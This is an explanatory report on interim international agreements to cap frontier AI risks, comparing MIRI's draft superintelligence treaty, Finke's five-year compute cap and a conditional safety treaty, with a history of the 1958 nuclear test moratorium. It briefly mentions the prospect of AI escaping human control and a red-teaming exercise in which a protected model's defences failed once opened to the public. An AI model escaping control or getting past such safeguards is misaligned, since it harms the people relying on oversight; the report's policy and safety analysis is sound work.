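# Interim international agreements to cap urgent AI risks while a comprehensive treaty is negotiated

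## What an interim agreement is and why one is proposed for AI

An interim agreement between states is one that the parties intend to keep only until a comprehensive agreement, which covers more and is meant to last, replaces it. Diplomats have long called such an agreement a *modus vivendi*, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* describes as a temporary or provisional agreement to be replaced by a more permanent and detailed one. States usually make it informally, and it never needs ratification, the formal act by which a state binds itself after signing.

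During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used an interim agreement to hold missile numbers steady while they negotiated the remaining issues. Some researchers now propose a similar agreement for artificial intelligence (AI). It would quickly put a few limits on the most dangerous capabilities for a set number of years while governments negotiate a lasting treaty.

### Interim agreements and their neighbours

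"Interim" describes an agreement's purpose, so an interim agreement can be a binding treaty or a promise with no legal force. A permanent treaty stays in force if nobody acts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had unlimited duration and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. An agreement with an end date usually expires unless the parties decide to extend it.

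A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, which parties may declare individually or agree to jointly. It stops the activity completely, whereas a cap would allow some of it, and it need not lead to a permanent agreement. Several nuclear powers stopped explosive testing under moratoriums in the 1990s, but the treaty that would ban all such tests has still not entered into force.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that is not legally binding. Binding treaties are the hardest agreements to reach and comparatively hard to leave, according to *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025). Political commitments can be quicker to make. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow each announced deep cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and each matched many of the other's steps. Governments sometimes choose the weaker form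 deliberately. They made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political agreement because a treaty would have needed approval from two-thirds of the US Senate (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, *Signed but Not Sealed*, 2026).

An interim agreement is easily confused with a framework convention because both come in two stages. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, define a framework convention as a treaty that starts with underspecified duties and specifies them later through protocols, which are further treaties attached to the first. In the ozone regime, for example, a 1985 convention committed states to general aims and research, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 added limits on chemicals.

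An interim agreement works in the opposite order, setting a hard numerical limit first and building the wider regime afterwards. Finke (2026) proposes this in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so states had time to study it before acting. AI development is fast and exponential, so Finke would impose restrictions from the first day and defer only the question of when to loosen them. Villalobos and Maas favour a hybrid of the two designs, a broad framework with specific obligations on the points where states already agree.

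### The parts that recur

The core of such an agreement is the cap, an upper limit on something the parties can count or test. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships and the bore of their guns. An agreement may also state a relaxation condition, which, once met, allows the parties to raise the cap. Such conditions are rare. Finke reviewed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most had rules for a state that wanted to leave early.

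A sunset clause ends an agreement, or one of its limits, on a set date unless the parties renew it. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years at a time. The default on expiry is whatever applies if the parties have agreed nothing new by the end date. START's later successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with no replacement, so the default was no limits. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the expiry also left the two largest nuclear arsenals without formal monitoring for the first time in decades. The Washington treaty had the opposite default, and would have continued after its first term until a party gave two years' notice.

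A review clause, which is milder, requires the parties to meet by a set time to reconsider the agreement or the charter of a body it created. The limits stay in force unless the parties change them at that meeting. *Article XIV* of the draft treaty on superintelligent AI from If Anyone Builds It provides for a conference in Geneva three years after the treaty enters into force.

A withdrawal clause lets one party leave after a notice period. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Each government judged that for itself, so the condition mostly just required it to give reasons.

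The last component is verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping the agreement. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Most agreements have no inspections like these. Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight: independent inspection, self-reporting, consultation and none. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight.

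### What treaty law supplies

Negotiators can rely on the general rules for written agreements between states under international law in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), rather than write every rule themselves. The United States signed the convention in 1970 but never ratified it. However, according to ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the US government regards many of its provisions as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. None of the rules below applies to political commitments.

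Article 18 covers the period between signature and entry into force. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A government that signed a cap on AI training and then rushed to complete a training run far above the limit would struggle to justify that under this rule. It could free itself from the obligation by announcing that it would not ratify, as President Trump did in 2019 with the Arms Trade Treaty.

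Article 25 matters more for an urgent cap. It lets states apply a treaty, or part of it, provisionally, before it has formally entered into force, if the text provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists at the United Nations, gives urgency and the wish to build trust as typical reasons for doing so. A cap could therefore bind states from the day they sign it. However, a state can normally end provisional application just by telling the others that it does not intend to become a party.

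Under Article 54, a treaty ends, or a party withdraws, as the text provides or when all the parties consent. If the text has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then a party must give at least twelve months' notice. When a treaty expires, Article 70 releases the parties from further performance unless the treaty provides otherwise. The New START outcome is therefore the legal default unless negotiators write a different one.

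Article 62 lets a party invoke changed circumstances as grounds for leaving only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state that caused the change by its own breach cannot rely on it. Finke suggests that the likeliest case for AI is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members. Even that case is doubtful, because researchers are already writing about the possibility and a negotiator could hardly call it unforeseen. Rapid progress in AI would be even harder to invoke. Parties that want to be able to leave for either reason would be safer writing that right into the agreement.

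### What an AI agreement would count

Proposed AI caps usually limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days at full speed. Real totals are lower because chips spend part of that time waiting for data. Training runs of that size need large buildings and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors can look for.

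Compute is only a proxy, though, for what a trained model can do. Governments worry in particular about dual-use capabilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Discussions of urgent risk usually single out three. The first is helping to design biological molecules, which can speed up vaccine work or help someone build a pathogen. The second is finding flaws in software, which helps engineers repair them and attackers exploit them. The third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This could bring about the other two capabilities sooner, along with AI's benefits.

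A compute limit also becomes a weaker stand-in for a limit on capabilities over time. Finke grants that it would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount of compute. A cap on capabilities would avoid this problem, but nobody yet has a definition of, say, dangerous cyber ability that a determined developer could not game. Choosing whether to cap compute or capabilities is the hardest drafting decision in an AI agreement.

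### The case for two steps

The argument for acting in two steps starts from how long treaties take. Most of the dates below come from *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), a study of ten arms control treaties based partly on interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts. The start date for the European talks comes from VCDNP (2025), a disarmament centre in Vienna. The count for the partial test ban begins with the 1958 talks, whereas Bennett starts with the final proposal of 1963.

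| Agreement | First formal proposal or talks | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban | 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958 | March 1970 | 12 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1968 | April 1997 | 29 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 | March 1975 | under 6 years |
| Conventional forces in Europe | 1974 | November 1992 | 18 years |
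| Comprehensive nuclear test ban | 1993 | not in force | 33 years so far |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2007 | August 2010 | 3 years |

The quickest entry is the cluster munitions ban. The states behind it set themselves a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so that no single government could block the text. Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out of the ban, and an AI cap without the United States and China would not cover most of the activity it was meant to limit.

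Something similar happened with the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened the process in spring 2022, and negotiations lasted roughly two years, according to GPPi, a think tank in Berlin. Villalobos and Maas note that the treaty has exceptions for national security, defence, private actors and work done before a system's release. A cap on training would have to apply to this pre-release work.

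A forecast from the Bristol AI Safety Centre uses the researcher Oliver Guest's estimate of how long an agreement to limit dangerous training runs would take. Guest expected about four years of negotiation after political leaders in the United States and China become seriously alarmed, and gave a 70% chance of entry into force within six months after that. The Centre's first guess was one to two years.

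AI develops faster than treaties are negotiated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports that the length of the software tasks AI systems could finish half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the trend held through Guest's four and a half years, that length would grow about two-hundredfold. This extrapolates from one kind of task, but even the slower estimates of growth would have to be far too high for a treaty to keep pace. Figures that Finke collected in 2026 also suggest rapid change. American models led Chinese ones by around seven months, and the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre had taken about four months.

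Proponents argue that states should first agree on what they can settle quickly. Agreeing on a single numerical limit requires settling fewer questions than agreeing on a treaty with its own inspectorate, voting rules and penalties. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues similarly recommend in *Who Watches?* that AI laboratories be placed under bilateral oversight in the near term while states lay the groundwork for multilateral institutions. Finke adds that restrictions could run for a fixed term as a stopgap while experts work out better conditions for relaxing them, and that this period would produce evidence about which conditions make sense.

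The table somewhat overstates how much faster an interim agreement would be. Bennett found that much of a treaty's long history is preparation and waiting for the right political moment, so a shock could shorten the wait for a comprehensive AI treaty too, and an interim agreement also has to wait for its moment. Verification is the better reason to expect a difference in negotiating time. According to Bennett, it makes negotiations harder to complete and the resulting treaty more effective, and the hardest technologies to control are those with widespread, tightly entangled civilian and military uses, such as AI.

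Limiting verification would save time in negotiations but probably little during ratification. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 128 agreements and found no significant relationship between demanding verification and the number of signatories that failed to ratify. They attribute these failures to domestic politics, and note that a longer wait makes it more likely that a new government will take office and change the country's position.

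### Two worries about stop-gaps

One of critics' two main worries about a stop-gap is that it becomes permanent. A crude cap and little checking, which negotiators accepted because they were temporary, would then stay in place. For example, states began to apply the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in 1948, while they planned a full trade organisation that never came into being. The agreement that replaced it and set up the World Trade Organization dates from 1994 (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

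The other worry is that a stop-gap removes the pressure for a full treaty. Bennett found that successful arms control treaties almost always came in response to a disaster or the threat of one. If a modest cap calms the public and lets leaders claim they have dealt with the problem, it may reduce the alarm needed to reach a comprehensive agreement. The stop-gap could then lapse with nothing to replace it.

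Past interim agreements can be used to test both claims. The obvious response to either is a firm end date, which keeps the temporary rules from continuing indefinitely and gives negotiators a deadline. But an end date also gives a party that dislikes the cap a reason to stall, because the cap normally lapses on that date if no treaty has replaced it.

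## Two draft AI agreements and how each would end

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft treaty that would halt advanced AI until the United States and China both agreed to lift the halt. In July 2026, Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, instead proposed an AI agreement with a cap that would lapse after five years unless the parties agreed otherwise.

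MIRI offers its draft, a comprehensive agreement, as an end goal for AI governance. The draft sets out limits in detail but includes little about when to lift them. Finke's proposal, which comes close to an interim agreement, takes a limit as given and deals only with lifting it.

### What MIRI would halt

Aaron Scher and three colleagues designed *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they think such a system, built with today's methods, could escape human control and cause human extinction. An executive council of the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and update the rules. Other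 states could join the agreement but would vote on the council only if it admitted them as members.

The rules would depend on the size of the training run. Developers could use up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they would have to show the technical body their code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The agreement would ban anything larger. Further training of models that predate the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP, and no treaty could recall the many that developers had released for anyone to download.

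The ban would start at less training compute than the leading models of 2025 used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody knows how large a training run must be before the result is dangerous, so Scher and colleagues chose a limit they thought safe, with some margin for better algorithms. They point out that the naval treaty of 1922 also set its limits below existing strength, so the powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

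These limits would be hard to enforce unless inspectors knew where the chips were. The agreement would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models, but only in declared facilities that inspectors could visit and monitor. If inspectors could not tell what a facility's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

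The plan is to find the largest clusters first, since they are the easiest to see and the quickest to reach the banned level. The times below assume the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | day 1 |
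| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

This timetable conflicts with the treaty text, which gives every party 120 days to find and declare all covered clusters. The smallest clusters would miss that deadline by well over a year. Undeclared clusters are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The table shows how little time even 1,000 of them would need.

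### Why the draft also restricts research

A fixed cap on compute becomes less restrictive over time, because each year developers need only about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research too, though they call this "normally a bad idea". The technical body could ban or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Inspectors would also compare each supervised training run with a list of permitted techniques. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had broken the research ban.

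Research is harder to check than chips. The draft relies on interviews with researchers, records of where they work, auditors placed inside high-risk organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They concede that a few people developing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

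Under a compute cap alone, AI capabilities would keep rising, and the halt would gradually weaken even if nobody lifted it. If the agreement's research ban worked, the halt would last until someone decided to end it.

The draft mostly does not restrict the running of finished models. This rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. If they could do more, inspectors would also have to monitor how the models were used, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and possibly infeasible. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so a government considering the draft today would have to reassess that judgement.

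### A rollout that leaves the cap until late

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all of this at once, and sketch one possible route in six stages. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Next they would negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them. The full agreement would follow in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be doing the research needed to make superintelligence safe, and then building it.

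MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, suggests that a crisis, a near miss or a surge of public support could start the process. The institute's researchers seem to have become more open to gradual steps. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that states might prefer to take smaller measures first but advises against it, arguing that the situation is already out of control.

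Under the six-stage route, no binding limit on training would apply until the fourth stage. The early stages are mostly political commitments about openness. Governments could agree to them quickly, and they would help develop verification, but AI developers could train models of any size in the meantime. An interim agreement would cap training during those early stages, before the parties had settled the research ban or the full system of inspections.

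### How the halt would end

The MIRI agreement would have no end date. The technical body could propose a higher training limit, and either the United States or China could veto it. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the limit alone, but only for thirty days. Amending the articles would require both governments' consent, while the other parties could only make recommendations. All the parties would meet every three years to review the agreement.

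The earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It spread this power more widely. Its council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council, and a simple majority could raise or lower the training limits, even over American or Chinese objections. Scher and colleagues instead gave the two leading AI powers a veto. They reasoned that an agreement adapts faster when fewer parties have to approve each change, but either power alone can still block one.

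A government that could not get the cap raised could still withdraw. The draft takes its "extraordinary events" clause from the Chemical Weapons Convention but lengthens the notice period from 90 days to twelve months. During that year, the departing state would have to hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The drafters found no ready precedent for this duty. If credible evidence later showed that the state was working towards superintelligence, it could still face what the draft calls protective actions, up to and including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

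A major power seems unlikely to honour those terms. A government that leaves because it wants to build advanced AI would want to keep its chips, and other states would hesitate to bomb the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions rather than give up its weapons. They suggest that parties could add stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences.

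The conditions for ending the halt appear in the commentary, not the articles. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders might wait until alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, has a record of solving problems over several years. Experts would also have to agree that its methods work on superintelligence. Strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems would have to be in place, and any further development would happen in a globally monitored project that "proceeds with due caution". Leaders could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

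The list is too imprecise to settle a dispute. It does not specify how many experts make a consensus, who chooses them, or how a method could be shown to work on superintelligence before anyone has built one. In practice, the halt would end when the US and Chinese governments both felt ready. The authors think this might take decades. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

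This design addresses one worry about end dates, because a party cannot end the cap by stalling. But a government has to accept a restriction on a technology from which it expects large gains, and its rival can prolong that restriction indefinitely. Even its drafters expect that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

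### Four criteria for lifting a cap

Finke addresses how the restrictions would be lifted, which MIRI left vague. The proposal starts with a cap on training compute signed by the NATO members and China, while some states with weaker but real AI capabilities stay outside. No party can remotely shut down another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. The parties would loosen the cap in steps, taking each step only when a condition for it is met.

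Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria:

- Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether the dangers of AI have really fallen. It has to hold up against companies that would try to satisfy the wording alone, and against anyone who would try to keep the cap in place after the danger had passed.
- Verifiability is whether all the parties can tell, without argument, that the condition holds.
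- Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom a state keeps to change its mind about AI and leave.
- Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

Conditions for ending an agreement tend to be harder to verify the more accurately they track safety. Anyone can check whether a date has passed, but that reveals nothing about safety. Governments want to know something closer to whether society could withstand a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which is much harder to establish.

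Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking assumes that governments fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect it to raise economic growth substantially. Such a government loses heavily if the cap ends too early or too late, so accuracy matters most to it. Fear also makes states more willing to accept intrusion, as when they let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. Less frightened governments would care more about keeping their freedom to leave.

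### Seven kinds of condition

Finke then grades seven approaches. The grades are one researcher's judgements, with no scoring method behind them.

| What would end or loosen the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
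| An absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

An agreement with no condition, like MIRI's articles, would end only when all the parties consented. Their consent would be some evidence that the danger had fallen, but one reluctant party could keep the cap in place long after it had. Finke rates the precedent for this approach as low in the text of the paper but medium in the table.

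A fixed time limit is the easiest condition to verify, and many treaties have one. But it is inaccurate, because the years pass whether or not anyone has made AI safer. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can also spend the remaining time preparing for a surge, for instance by buying chips and designing training runs to start once it ends. The parties might then have to restrict preparation as well as training, which would be harder to enforce. Finke adds that the approaching date would give everyone with an interest in the outcome an occasion to lobby.

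Allowing states to withdraw after extraordinary events protects sovereignty best, since each state decides which events are extraordinary. For the same reason, a withdrawal reveals little about whether AI has become safe. Other parties may not accept the withdrawal as valid. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise it.

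The parties could also raise the cap after a period without serious incidents. Companies would keep selling existing models under the agreement, so there would still be incidents to count. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 in 2025. The grades for this option look generous, because it is often unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a particular harm, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents. Most importantly, a lack of serious incidents with limited models is poor evidence about the more powerful models the parties would be deciding whether to allow.

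A single global AI project, which is also on MIRI's list, would remove the race between companies that now makes it hard for any of them to slow down. It would be easy to tell whether such a project existed. But creating one would take a level of cooperation that states have perhaps never achieved, and the project could become more powerful than some of its members. If the condition named countries that had to take part, any one of them could keep the cap in place by staying out. The project's members would still have to decide how fast to proceed.

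Preparedness is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy. It covers both AI safety research and society's ability to cope with AI's effects, such as cyberattacks or sudden unemployment. The parties might appoint a council of experts and raise the cap when the council approved. They could ask the council for an overall forecast, such as the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Finke doubts that governments would accept the forecast as binding, because they might weigh the risks differently or be more or less cautious than the experts.

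The alternative is to give the council a narrower technical question. Finke considers mathematical proofs that a system meets its safety requirements, a complete account of the concepts a model uses to reach its outputs, and tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful content. Even a reasonable test of the last kind can easily mislead. In one case, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking a protected system, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the first result had been the condition for relaxing the cap, the parties would have raised it because of a defence that was about to fail.

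By Finke's ranking, preparedness is the best of the seven, but nobody can yet write it down as a test that states would trust. Finke recommends postponing the choice rather than adopting any of the versions above.

### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke proposes a five-year cap. During that time, the parties would set up a new organisation to draft conditions for relaxing it, which would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise as they met them. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. Any party could leave earlier on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

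The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members would need to be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when work began would be free at about the time the data centre was ready. Finke notes that the notice period is fairly short by treaty standards, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86 international agreements.

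The calculation depends on how high the cap is. Finke assumes a limit near what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run, which would require a very large building. At MIRI's ban of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider could use existing premises, because 1,000 H100s would fit there and could reach that level in twelve days. Four months would then be far too slow. Faster construction would also shorten the safe period, while good monitoring of the world's chips would lengthen it by giving members earlier warning.

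The notice period for withdrawal serves opposite purposes in the two drafts. MIRI's twelve months give the remaining parties time to ensure that the departing state cannot build dangerous AI, while Finke's four months let the departing state resume AI development before an outsider overtakes it. A short notice period therefore helps protect members against outsiders, but it leaves them more vulnerable to each other. With the United States about seven months ahead of China, if either gave four months' notice, the other would have little chance to do anything except leave as well.

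If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty is a weaker example than Finke's appendix suggests. The appendix places Japan's notice of termination at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave notice in December 1934, less than thirteen years after the signing. The treaty had no clause for extraordinary events, but a dissatisfied Japan still ended it for all parties on 31 December 1936, the earliest date its text allowed.

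### The ozone convention in reverse

Finke borrows the two-stage approach of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 ozone treaty, but reverses the order. The parties would agree on restrictions first and on the conditions for loosening them later.

After several years under a cap, researchers would know whether safety work had continued without access to ever larger models, and the parties could use that knowledge to write better conditions.

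Imposing the cap first also changes who gains from delay. Chemical companies could keep producing while the ozone negotiators discussed limits, so a government that opposed limits had no reason to hurry. Under an existing cap, a government that wants larger models has a reason to cooperate in the early years, because the limit cannot rise until the others agree on conditions. That reason disappears as the fifth year approaches, because the cap will soon expire with or without conditions.

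### A party that refuses to agree

The proposal's weak point is that a government wanting the cap to end can reject whatever conditions the new organisation drafts and then refuse the two-year extension. It need not break any rule, give notice or claim that extraordinary events have occurred. An extension would only postpone the problem to the seventh year.

Finke requires agreement because the new organisation, if it decided alone, might set conditions that are too lax for governments that worry a great deal about AI or too strict for those that worry less. A government that foresaw either outcome might never sign. For cases where unanimity looks unlikely, Finke offers a variation that requires only the consent of a chosen group of parties.

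The variation would stop a small member from delaying the rest. It would not stop the United States or China from doing so, because any workable group has to include both. The Montreal Protocol on ozone goes further. As a last resort, a two-thirds majority can adjust its limits on the chemicals it already covers, and the decision binds every party. A superpower is unlikely to accept a similar vote over its most advanced technology.

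The weakness matters even though any party could leave on four months' notice, because letting the agreement lapse does less harm to a state's reputation than withdrawing. A state that withdraws has to act publicly and defend its reasons, while one that lets the agreement lapse can blame the conditions or the other side. Refusing to renew would free the rival as well, so it appeals only to a government that prefers an open race to a shared limit, and no clause is likely to hold such a government for long. But Finke assumes that reputation is the main thing holding the great powers to the cap, so an exit that does it little harm is a serious flaw.

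The flaw comes from what happens by default when the agreement expires, and it could exist with any set of conditions. If the cap continued until the parties agreed on something else, a government that wanted larger models would have to negotiate or openly withdraw. That would move the proposal closer to MIRI's design, but a cautious government could then keep the cap in place by refusing every condition. Any default strengthens the side that prefers it to a new agreement.

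### A treaty that pauses when tests fail

Another design, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), avoids a general halt. Government AI safety institutes, which several countries have set up to test advanced models, would examine each model above a compute threshold during its development. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work, traces the idea in *New AI safety treaty paper out* to an article it published in *Time* the year before.

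The treaty would let the institutes choose the threshold. Their starting points could differ widely, since the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would begin regulation at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some of the researchers they cite would revisit the threshold once a year and others every couple of months.

The recommended provisions include no duration, end date or withdrawal clause. A relaxation condition is less necessary here than under a general cap, because each pause would apply to a particular model and could end when the institute changed its finding. Developers whose models passed would lose little, so the treaty should be easier to sign than either of the others.

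The proposal depends on evaluations, but Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to make these valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the British institute has said its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. The proposal is also ambiguous. One sentence requires institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, while the next calls for a pause if they determine that it does. If the institutes cannot tell whether a model poses such a risk, the first sentence would require a pause and the second would not.

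The institutes would probably also have to accept one another's results, because security rules may keep foreign testers out of the most sensitive tests. The United States and China would then each largely decide whether their own models had to pause.

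## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 and the partial ban of 1963

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government declared its own halt and policed its own compliance. The halt ended after nearly three years, when the Soviet Union began a series of tests that included the most powerful bomb ever exploded. In 1963 the same governments settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests for later. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which was meant to cover underground tests as well, has still not entered into force.

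### A halt without a treaty

The public wanted a ban mainly because of fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Many doctors and biologists then warned that tests would spread radioactive material worldwide, according to *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005), a history of the main Soviet test site in the Arctic.

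The Soviet Union was the first to announce a halt to its nuclear tests, in March 1958. President Eisenhower objected in his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series of tests, and that it reserved the right to resume if the United States carried out a series it had already announced. The United States went ahead with that series.

That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that monitoring a test ban was technically possible. In response, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to stop American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He would then renew the halt a year at a time under a negotiated agreement, provided that an inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on larger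 arms control measures. This would have been an interim agreement with yearly conditions for renewal, but the governments never concluded one, and only the one-year pause took effect.

The talks opened on 31 October 1958, but the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November. Khrushchev had agreed to the date for negotiations but not to a moratorium. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer obliged to suspend testing but would do so "for the time being". The moratorium survived its first week only because he chose to overlook the Soviet tests.

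### Why the Geneva talks stalled

The Geneva experts had proposed about 180 control posts worldwide, which they thought could identify explosions down to 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They had little evidence for underground explosions. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told colleagues that the experts had to judge the system largely from a single underground test.

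The United States exploded several more bombs underground in October 1958, just before the moratorium. The ground shook less than expected, and American scientists raised their estimate of the smallest explosion the network could identify to about 20 kilotons. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter pointed out that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity, which would make the signal hundreds of times weaker, an effect known as decoupling. Soviet experts rejected much of the American analysis, and the two sides lost the technical agreement that had made the talks possible.

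Seismometers also could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. Doubtful cases required on-site inspection, but the Soviet leadership regarded foreign inspectors as spies. American negotiators wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow offered three. By early 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and Khrushchev was offering two or three. Beyond this small difference in numbers, the two sides had never settled how large an area inspectors could search or who would choose the sites.

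Eisenhower (1960), in *The President's News Conference*, tried to get around the problem by proposing to end tests in every environment where the parties could already monitor a ban. Underground, the ban would cover tests that registered above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union was willing to accept this if all three governments also stopped smaller underground tests, without inspection. An agreement seemed possible until May 1960, when a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed.

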